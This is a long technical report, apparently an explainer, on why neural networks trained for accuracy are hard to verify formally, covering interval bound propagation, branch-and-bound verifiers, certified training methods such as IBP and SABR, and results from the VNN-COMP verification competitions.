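# Generalization and Verifiability in Neural Networks: Why They Conflict and Whether Excess Capacity Can Reconcile Them

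## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what might that cost?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs tried. Engineers would like such proofs for networks in aircraft, medical devices and power grids, where a single bad output can do serious harm. But the networks that perform best have usually been the hardest to prove anything about, and networks trained to be easier to verify have usually been less accurate.

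Most of the work concerns ReLU networks. Such a network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the sum z. If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called the parameters, until the answers fit a set of labelled examples.

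Researchers fit a network to those examples so that it will perform well on data that played no part in its training. How well it does so is called generalization. In *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) call generalization the primary objective of learning methods. Researchers estimate it by holding back a test set and counting the network's correct answers on it.

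### Testing, attacking and proving

A network can generalize well and still fail on inputs almost identical to ones it gets right. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 0.65% of the test images. The researchers then searched for small changes to each image that would cause an error. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 27.72%. With a limit of 0.2, it rose to 99.57%.

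The limit on the change is the perturbation radius, written ε. A norm measures the size of the change, and the usual choice here is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

A search of this kind is called an attack. The common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds ε. A successful attack produces a counterexample that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that their network still classified as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same radius of 0.1 that made the network classify it as a two.

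Only a proof rules out every allowed change. The property to prove is local robustness. For an input x with correct class y, and with f_k(x) standing for the network's score for class k, it says:

f_y(x′) > f_k(x′) for every class k ≠ y and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The same condition can be checked with one number, the smallest margin over all the allowed x′, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x exactly when this minimum is above zero. Computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard, so most verifiers look for a lower bound that is easier to compute. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum, which proves the network is robust at x.

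A verifier can therefore return a proof, a counterexample, or no decision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) sets out the two standards by which researchers judge verifiers, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property. For a sound verifier, completeness amounts to always reaching an answer, given enough time. An attack program that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete but not sound, because it labels every robust input correctly but also labels some fragile inputs robust.

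Soundness matters more than completeness, since a false proof is worse than none. The annual verification competition scores tools accordingly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an undecided case earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, which gave one.

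Even when they are sound, the proofs discussed here cover only the network as a mathematical function, and a deployed copy can differ from it. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In one common format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this to build networks whose behavior changes with the hardware and software that run them, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

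### Three accuracies and two costs

Once proof enters, "accuracy" can mean three things:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, whether or not anyone can prove it.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved correct classification under every allowed perturbation.

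For a given network and radius, certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is easy to measure. Robust accuracy is usually not known exactly, but an attack gives an upper bound on it and a verifier gives a lower bound. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues checked one of their networks with two verifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A quick method certified about 44% of the test images, and a much slower solver certified about 50%.

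Ladner and colleagues recently described a convolutional network, trained partly for provability, that reaches 85.37% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the test images and ran out of time, at 1,000 seconds per image, on another 14.33%. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. Of the 25 points between clean and certified accuracy, about 11 are images with a known counterexample, and the other 14 are images that could be fragile, or robust but unproved. For a network of the same design at radius 8/255, clean accuracy was 57.74% and certified accuracy was 34.60%. The verifier left only 1.32% of the images undecided, so nearly all of that gap comes from images that really are fragile.

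The total loss from wanting guarantees splits accordingly. Let S be the clean accuracy of a network trained only for accuracy, and let R and C be the robust and certified accuracy of the network that replaces it. Then

S − C = (S − R) + (R − C).

S − R is the accuracy given up to be robust, and R − C is the robustness that exists but has not been proved. Better verifiers can shrink R − C without changing the network, but they cannot reduce S − R.

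Interpreting S − R as what a network gives up for robustness requires care, because making a network easier to verify can also reduce its robustness. For example, in 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and examined them at a radius of 1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
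| For accuracy only | 51.16% | 0% | none obtained |
| Against attacks | 48.48% | 29.97% | none obtained |
| For provability | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

For the provable network alone, robust accuracy is between 6.13% and 9.12%, so the formula assigns at least 42 of the 45 lost points to robustness and at most 3 to missing proofs. But the network trained against attacks kept almost all of its clean accuracy and withstood the attack on nearly 30% of images. If it was truly robust on all of those images, robustness required losing only about 21 points, and the other 24 were lost to make robustness provable. Nobody can say on how many of them it was truly robust, since an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

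The losses from making a network robust and from making it provably robust are best defined by comparison with the most robust network that anyone could train if proofs took no effort. The loss from robustness is the accuracy that even this network lacks. The loss from provable robustness is everything lost beyond that, either as robustness that no verifier can confirm or as robustness and accuracy that training sacrificed to make the proofs easy.

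### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a bound by passing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the layers. It is the bounding method that matters most for the question of capacity. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, and according to Gowal and colleagues, it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

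Interval bound propagation begins with an interval for each input, from x − ε to x + ε. At a layer with weights W and biases b, it represents each interval by a midpoint m and a radius r. The new midpoints are Wm + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. At a ReLU, it applies max(0, ·) to both ends of each interval. At the output, it subtracts the upper limit of each wrong class's score from the lower limit of the correct class's score. If every result is positive, the network is robust at x.

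Information is lost at the minus signs, as a network with two hidden neurons shows. Its single input x lies within a radius of 1 around 2, so x is in [1, 3]. Both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x), so h₁ = h₂ = x on this range. The output y = 2h₁ − h₂ represents the margin, and the task is to prove that it is positive.

Since both neurons equal x, the output is 2x − x = x, and its true range is [1, 3]. It is always positive. IBP goes through the following steps:

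1. The input has midpoint 2 and radius 1.
2. Each hidden neuron has the interval [1, 3], again with midpoint 2 and radius 1. So far nothing is lost.
3. The output has midpoint 2·2 − 1·2 = 2 and radius 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, which gives the interval [−1, 5].

The lower limit is negative, so IBP cannot prove the property even though it is true. A value of −1 would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, but no single x produces both. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and ignores that h₁ and h₂ always move together.

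Now change the output weights from (2, −1) to (1, 0). The output is h₁, which is x on this range as before, and in fact the two networks agree for every possible input. IBP now returns exactly [1, 3], and the proof goes through. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 computes this same function, and the pairs differ greatly in how well IBP handles them. Tightness, the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes, measures the difference:

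| Output weights | True range | IBP interval | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | 1 |
| (½, ½) | [1, 3] | [1, 3] | 1 |
| (2, −1) | [1, 3] | [−1, 5] | 1/3 |
| (10, −9) | [1, 3] | [−17, 21] | 1/19 |

For weights (a, 1 − a), the tightness is 1 / (|a| + |1 − a|). It equals 1 when a is between 0 and 1, and falls toward zero as the weights grow large and nearly cancel.

Cancellation also makes IBP loose in larger networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves a condition for two-layer networks without ReLUs, which is how the example behaves while both neurons stay on. IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite signs. The paper also shows IBP failing on a small ReLU classifier. The wrong class's score always stays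 at least 0.3 below the right one's, so the network is robust, but the IBP bound allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6.

Verifiability depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. A verifier can certify one network and fail to certify another that gives identical answers to every input and therefore has the same clean and robust accuracy.

Stronger verifiers also depend on the weights, although they could handle this example easily. A verifier that carried the formulas h₁ = x and h₂ = x forward, instead of two separate intervals, would obtain y = x and finish at once. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents a program that rewrites a network without changing its function. In the paper's worked example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) is always on because its sum always lies between 3 and 7.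 The program replaces it with two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5), and a third that recombines them into the original value. The first two are unstable, meaning the verifier's bounds allow them to be either on or off. This raises the number of on-off combinations that a verifier may have to consider from 4 to 16.

Li and Nguyen applied this to existing test problems and ran four leading verifiers on the results. On a set of fully connected MNIST networks, the average slowdown was more than fivefold. On some convolutional and residual networks, cases that had taken less than 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200 seconds. Because the rewriting doesn't change the function a network computes, the function can't explain the slowdown. The rewriting does add neurons and a layer, so the larger size may explain part of it.

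When a verifier fails to prove that a network is robust, it is usually hard to tell whether the network is robust anyway. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing 225 cases that can be proved robust by hand. One family uses pairs of neurons that receive the same signal s with different biases, b larger than c. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can never be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately may compute a negative lower bound for it, much as IBP does for 2h₁ − h₂. With ten minutes per case, α,β-CROWN gave the right answer on 36 of the 46 cases in this family and on 193 of all 225. The networks are artificial, and some were designed to be difficult, so the failure rate can't be applied to other networks, but the results show that a leading verifier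 can fail to confirm robustness that is there.

### Excess capacity and the claim about it

If one function can have both easy and hard sets of weights, it matters how many sets of weights are available. Excess capacity, or over-parameterization, means having more parameters than are needed to fit the training data, and modern networks have a lot of it. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the labels of standard image sets with random ones, and ordinary networks still learned every training example without error. Those networks did no better than chance on test images. With the true labels, networks of the same size can have only a small gap between training and test performance. The ability to fit random labels evidently does not prevent good generalization. Classic theory does not explain why, because it ties generalization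 to limits on what a network can fit.

This report examines the claim that excess capacity could also reconcile generalization with verifiability. A network with many spare parameters has many sets of weights that fit the training data. Some of them should generalize well, and some of those should compute their function without the cancellations and unstable neurons that defeat verifiers. If such weights exist and training can be steered to them, the same network could be both accurate and verifiable, but either condition could fail. The two-neuron network shows why training might not find them. One hidden neuron would have been enough, and IBP would have handled it exactly, but the spare neuron allowed the weights (10, −9) as well as (½, ½).

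The phrase "generalization versus verifiability" sums up several separate findings, not a theorem that the two must conflict. Networks trained only for accuracy are hard to verify. Certified training, which optimizes a bound on the worst-case loss, yields networks that are less accurate on clean data. Training against attacks can also lower clean accuracy, even when nobody attempts a proof. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the usual name for the effect, the "robustness-accuracy trade-off", comes from work on training against attacks, and that it remains mostly unexplored for certified training. These findings may have different causes, so extra capacity might remove the accuracy loss that comes from making robustness provable without reducing the loss that comes from robustness itself.

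## Why is a network trained only for accuracy hard to verify?

Training a network only for accuracy usually leaves it fragile, so there is little robustness to prove. It also leaves many unstable neurons, which make it hard to prove what robustness the network has. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for accuracy alone. They ran α,β-CROWN on 200 test images per network at a radius of 2/255, with a limit of 180 seconds per image. The verifier proved robustness for one image on each of the two smaller networks and for none on the largest. Each network's accuracy under attack was only 10%, so for most images there was no robustness to prove.

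Fragility explains much less of the failure on an MNIST network with about two million parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained against attacks. At a radius of 0.1, the network's accuracy under attack was 98.0%, and α,β-CROWN proved 94.5% of the test cases. At a radius of 0.2, accuracy under attack was still 96.1%, but α,β-CROWN proved only 2.3%. The share of stable neurons, which the verifier's bounds show to be always on or always off, fell from 78.4% to 17.2%. The verifier ran out of time on most of the unproved images, averaging 117.5 of the allowed 120 seconds on images for which it found no counterexample, though some of the unproved images may be fragile in ways that the attack missed.

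### Exact verification is NP-complete

In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, along with a proof that exact verification is NP-complete. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for every other problem in NP, and nobody has found such a method.

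Strictly, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it takes one run of the network. Finding one can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. A small ReLU network can encode any such puzzle. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, let each input range over [0, 1], and build the hidden layer from these parts:

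- For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Every other clause gets a neuron of the same kind.
- For each variable x, two neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, and y₂ the sum of the differences for the variables. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 must consist of zeros and ones and make every clause true. The property "no such input exists" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that could always check it quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

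So unless every NP problem has a fast method, which most computer scientists doubt, no complete verifier can be fast on every network. But this result concerns the worst case, and a given network may still be easy to verify. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles in much this way. The puzzles had up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ choices of values. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100, with less than two minutes for each. The competition also included "two-level lattice" networks, whose special structure allows fast verification. These had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN and several other tools solved every case.

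NP-completeness doesn't explain why a particular trained network is hard to verify, either. A network that encodes no puzzle can still be too hard for every verifier, while another that computes the same function with different weights can be easy, as the two-neuron example showed. NP-completeness also doesn't prevent training from favoring weights that are easy to verify. The difficulty for a given network depends on how many of its neurons are unstable and how much precision the verifier's bounds lose at each one.

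### Splitting unstable neurons

A ReLU network is hard to analyze only because its neurons can switch on and off. If we knew which neurons were on and which were off, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and finding the smallest margin would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The bounds already determine the states of the stable neurons, so the verifier only has to deal with the unstable ones.

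Most leading verifiers deal with unstable neurons by branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, and from these a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and divide the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on (z ≥ 0) and one with it off (z ≤ 0).
3. Recompute the bounds in each case. They are usually tighter, because the neuron is now linear and the new condition excludes some inputs.
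4. Repeat for every case that is still open. Stop when all cases are proved, or when one of them yields a genuine counterexample.

With k unstable neurons, a verifier can keep splitting until each is fixed on or off, which gives up to 2ᵏ cases. The maximum is about a million cases for 20 unstable neurons and about 10³⁰ for 100. Each neuron that becomes stable halves this maximum.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep neurons stable. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues tested has about 62,000 hidden neurons, going by its layer sizes. When trained only for accuracy, it had an average of 0.0% stable neurons at a radius of 2/255. No computer could check anything close to 2⁶²⁰⁰⁰ cases, so a proof is possible only if the bounds become positive after relatively few splits.

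### The triangle relaxation and its limit

To obtain good bounds without splitting, a verifier can replace each unstable neuron with a set of linear inequalities that its true behavior always satisfies. This is called a relaxation. Suppose the input z of a neuron lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The output h = ReLU(z) then satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

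On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows two sides of the triangle, and the rest is error. The area is u|l|/2, so a neuron adds the most error when its range extends far on both sides of zero. Unstable neurons therefore multiply the cases and also loosen the bounds that determine how many cases a verifier must examine.

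Since all the constraints are linear, a linear program can find the smallest margin they allow. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues describe two verifiers that work this way, Neurify and Fast-and-Complete. Both use interval analysis to find the bounds l and u for each neuron, then solve the relaxed problem. A solution with a negative margin may be a real counterexample or only a product of the relaxation. If it is only a product of the relaxation, the verifier splits a neuron and tries again.

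A small example shows the relaxation failing and a split repairing it. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let the margin be

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) + 0.1.

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so y is always at least 0.1. Both neurons are unstable. The triangle relaxation allows the second neuron to be as large as (x + 1)/4, which is ¼ at x = 0, where its true value is 0. The first neuron is also 0 at x = 0, so the relaxation allows y to be −0.15.

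Splitting on the first neuron now gives two cases, both of which can be proved. When x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and y is exactly 0.1. When x ≥ 0, the first neuron equals x and the new triangle limits the second to at most x/2, so y is at least 0.1 + x/2.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −0.4 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.15 |
| Triangle relaxation after one split | 0.1 |
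| True minimum | 0.1 |

One split was enough, even though two unstable neurons could have required four cases.

Better inequalities for the individual neurons would not have avoided the split, because the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u. Given the same l and u, any method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape must therefore allow everything that the triangles allow. Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in 2019. To get past it, a verifier has to consider several neurons together or split them. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN combines splitting with cutting planes, extra linear constraints that remove some of the impossible combinations.

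The competition results show roughly how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property from relaxed bounds, without splitting. It proved 54 properties of ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Several tools that split proved 139, every true property in the set.

### Training for easier proofs

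Training can try to make a network easier to verify by producing fewer unstable neurons. In 2019 Xiao and colleagues introduced ReLU stability training, which adds a penalty when a neuron's lower and upper limits have opposite signs. This pushes both limits to the same side of zero. But the limits depend on the radius, and Liu and colleagues argue that the benefit can disappear when a verifier checks the network at a different radius from the one used in training.

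Liu and colleagues' method, neuron behavior consistency, does not need the limits. For each training image x, a search like the one used in an attack looks for a nearby image x′ on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on x. The loss is lower when x and x′ produce similar values entering the neurons in each layer and similar final outputs. Smaller layers count for more because the researchers expected that constraining the large middle layers would limit what the network could learn. The method checks only one nearby image at a time, so it makes neurons more likely to be stable but cannot guarantee that they are.

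The methods were tuned to reach similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 so that the comparison would be fair. The table gives results at a radius of 2/255 for the smallest network (about 170,000 parameters) and the largest (about 2.5 million).

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, accuracy only | 77.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
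| Small, against attacks | 69.6% | 54.3% | 39.5% | 50.8% |
| Small, ReLU stability | 69.3% | 56.7% | 44.5% | 60.9% |
| Small, consistency | 69.0% | 56.4% | 46.0% | 77.6% |
| Small, consistency, tuned for accuracy | 75.0% | 56.1% | 33.0% | 46.3% |
| Large, accuracy only | 84.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Large, against attacks | 77.8% | 60.1% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| Large, ReLU stability | 78.0% | 61.2% | 2.5% | 21.9% |
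| Large, consistency | 77.0% | 66.7% | 25.6% | 80.1% |
| Large, consistency, tuned for accuracy | 83.3% | 61.0% | 1.0% | 5.6% |

On the small network, training against attacks already made many proofs possible, and the two stability methods added only a few points. The average case took 30.9 seconds after ReLU stability training and 27.3 after consistency training, compared with 41.7 after training against attacks.

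On the large network, only consistency training much increased the share of cases the verifier proved, and only when clean accuracy fell by about seven points. When it fell by one point, the verifier proved just 1% of cases. On the small network, consistency training raised the share proved from 0.5% to 33% while lowering clean accuracy by only 2.6 points, to 75.0%. ReLU stability training at the same clean accuracy reached only 1.5%.

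The large network was harder to verify than the small one, even though 80% of its neurons were stable and only half of the small one's were. The number of unstable neurons helps to explain this. Based on their layer sizes, the large network still had about 12,000 unstable neurons, while the small one had about 2,400 after training against attacks.

The researchers tuned the methods to similar accuracies, so the table doesn't show how much a method lowers accuracy when it isn't tuned. In a separate experiment, they trained the networks for a radius of 8/255 with default settings. The large network's clean accuracy was 64.9% after consistency training and 75.5% after training against attacks. At a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved 39% of cases after consistency training, up from 9% after training against attacks, but accuracy under attack was 57.8%, down from 64.5%. Consistency training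 therefore probably made the network less robust as well as less accurate, even though it made more cases provable.

The loss of accuracy was much smaller on MNIST. At a radius of 0.1, the largest network took an average of 4.0 seconds after consistency training, compared with 19.0 seconds after training against attacks, and its clean accuracy was 99.0% rather than 99.3%. ReLU stability training gave no speed-up, with an average of 20.6 seconds.

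Increasing the weight of the consistency term eventually stops raising the share of cases that can be proved. On 50 test cases with the small CIFAR-10 network, increasing the weight from 0 to 3 raised the share proved from 0 to 34% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 70.0%. Increasing it further, to 9, made proofs faster but lowered accuracy by another four points, and the share proved fell slightly to 32%.

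Lin and colleagues' method, T4V ("training for verification"), targets the bounds rather than the switching. Interval analysis loses information when positive and negative weights cancel. They prove that if all the weights within each layer have the same sign, passing intervals through a series of purely linear layers gives bounds as tight as multiplying the layers together first. They therefore penalize the size of the weights, nine times as heavily for negative weights as for positive ones. A setting α controls how much the ordinary loss counts relative to this penalty.

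The researchers tested the method with Fast-and-Complete on three fully connected MNIST networks and one convolutional CIFAR-10 network. They report the share of correctly classified images on which the verifier finished within the time limit, 60 seconds for MNIST and 120 for CIFAR-10. On the MNIST networks with two hidden layers, this share rose as high as 90%, and much of the gain came with little loss of accuracy. The network with five hidden layers lost more accuracy. Finding a counterexample also counts as finishing, but the gains are unlikely to come from networks becoming more fragile, because robustness under attack also improved when the ordinary loss was only for accuracy. When the researchers also trained for robustness with an IBP loss, the five-layer network worked only within a narrow range of settings, and outside that range the results varied greatly between training runs.

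Lin and colleagues justify their approach by arguing that excess capacity lets training choose among many networks with similar loss. Their results support this for small networks on an easy task. For larger networks, Lin and colleagues leave open whether verifiability fundamentally conflicts with accuracy or whether training just has to find the right solution.

### What verifiers can check in 2026

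The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. Almost a third of the cases, however, came from one set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the tool solved all of those. Its results on other sets varied widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
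|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators with five inputs | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
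| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, had no unsolved cases, while vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters had 77. The type of network matters because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The size of the input region also matters. The ACAS Xu networks and the image generators have only five inputs, and some VGG-16 cases allowed changes to only one pixel.

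The solve rates can't be applied to ordinary test images, because the teams that proposed the benchmarks selected the cases. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets, they removed images that a simple bounding method could verify. They also removed transformer cases with a known counterexample, so a false proof on that set would probably go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this result may be unreliable because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

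Many of the image networks had also been trained in ways that make them easier to verify. The transformers were trained against attacks, and the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with a verifier's bounds. Successful verification of these networks is therefore little evidence that networks trained only for accuracy can be verified.

Verifiers are improving, but VNN-COMP, the competition between them, does not measure by how much. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years, and the largest network was the same VGG-16. The organizers scale each tool's score against that year's best tool, so a higher score may not mean that a tool solved more problems. They also tightened the rules for counterexamples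 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues suggest problem sets designed to track progress from year to year for future competitions.

Still, there are some signs of progress. The 2026 competition included a set of 120 cases, some on original networks and others on networks that Li and Nguyen's program had rewritten to have more unstable neurons. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved them all. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second overall, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

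The 2026 edition also added a set of problems from networks produced by certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes an attack-based loss with an IBP bound. Two of these networks served earlier as examples of certified accuracy. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it reached an answer in 95% of the 60,000 cases. For one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, it proved 66% of the images robust, compared with at most 0.5% for the accuracy-only networks of Liu and colleagues at the same radius. The designs and time limits differed, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

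The remaining 5% of cases still took a lot of computing time. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 cases of varying difficulty, 18 of which had timed out before. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, 27 by proof and 11 by counterexample, and 21 were not solved by any tool.

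## Why does training for verifiability lower accuracy?

Verifiers can prove most properties of networks produced by certified training, but those networks classify fewer unaltered images correctly. The two main ways to make a network verifiable both restrict it more than robustness requires, because they constrain how the network computes its function as well as the function itself. Interval training minimizes a loss computed from interval bounds, which penalizes unstable neurons and weights that cancel. Lipschitz methods limit how fast the network's output can change, which rules out layers that stretch some directions much more than others.

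### Training on interval bounds

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. If zᵢ is the correct class's score minus the score of wrong class i, the loss on one image is

L = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ)),

which is close to zero when every zᵢ is large and positive. Training for robustness would ideally minimize the largest value that this loss takes over all the allowed perturbations. Computing that value is as hard as exact verification, so every method substitutes an approximation. Training against attacks uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which can't exceed the true worst case. IBP training uses a bound that can't fall below it:

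L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP.

For each training image x, IBP training goes through these steps:

1. Form the box of all inputs within ε of x, and pass it through the network with IBP.
2. Take the lower limit of each zᵢ.
3. Put these lower limits into the cross-entropy formula, which gives L_IBP.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces L_IBP.

Training is unstable if it starts at the full radius, so Gowal and colleagues raised the radius ε gradually from zero while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to L_IBP. Kaulen and colleagues describe this schedule as taking hundreds of passes through the data. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it with better initial network weights, normalization layers and an extra penalty.

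The two-neuron network from the introduction, with output weights (a, 1 − a), shows how L_IBP penalizes cancellation. With x between 1 and 3, IBP computes a lower limit of 2 − |a| − |1 − a| for the margin. The ordinary loss at x = 2 is 0.13 for every a, but L_IBP is 0.31 when a is ½, 1.31 when a is 2, and 17 when a is 10. Training on L_IBP would therefore shrink a until the cancellation disappeared. This would not lower accuracy here, because the network can compute the same function without cancellation. Accuracy falls when a network needs cancellation to compute an accurate function, or when training fails to find weights that avoid it.

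In larger networks the bound can easily dominate training. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) splits the worst score difference that IBP allows into the difference at the center of the box and the radius of the output interval. Training can reduce the loss by classifying the center better or by shrinking the radius. The radius tends to be very large because most linear and convolutional layers multiplied it by 10 to 100. Even if each layer multiplied it by only 10 and each ReLU between layers halved it, seven layers would enlarge it more than 150,000 times.

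Müller and colleagues also measured how much the two goals conflict on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. They compared the direction in which each training loss pushes the weights with the direction that changes the ordinary loss fastest. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.56 for L_IBP.

IBP training also switches many neurons off. On unaltered images, 26% of neurons were on in the IBP-trained network, compared with 37% in the network trained against attacks. IBP's bounds left only 1.2% of neurons unstable in the first network, compared with 65.5% in the second. The IBP-trained network was easier to verify partly because fewer neurons contributed to each answer.

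### Weakening the penalty: SABR and MTL-IBP

Müller and colleagues proposed SABR ("small adversarial bounding regions") to reduce this pressure. It passes only a small part of the allowed region through the network:

1. Run an attack to find an input x* within ε of x that has a high loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1. If any pixel of x* differs from x by more than (1 − λ)ε, pull it back to that limit.
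3. Draw a box of radius λε around the result. This small box lies entirely inside the full region.
4. Pass the small box through the network with IBP, and compute the cross-entropy from the lower limits.

At λ = 1, SABR is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes training against attacks. The SABR loss leaves out most of the region, so it isn't a true bound on the worst case. The final proofs are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

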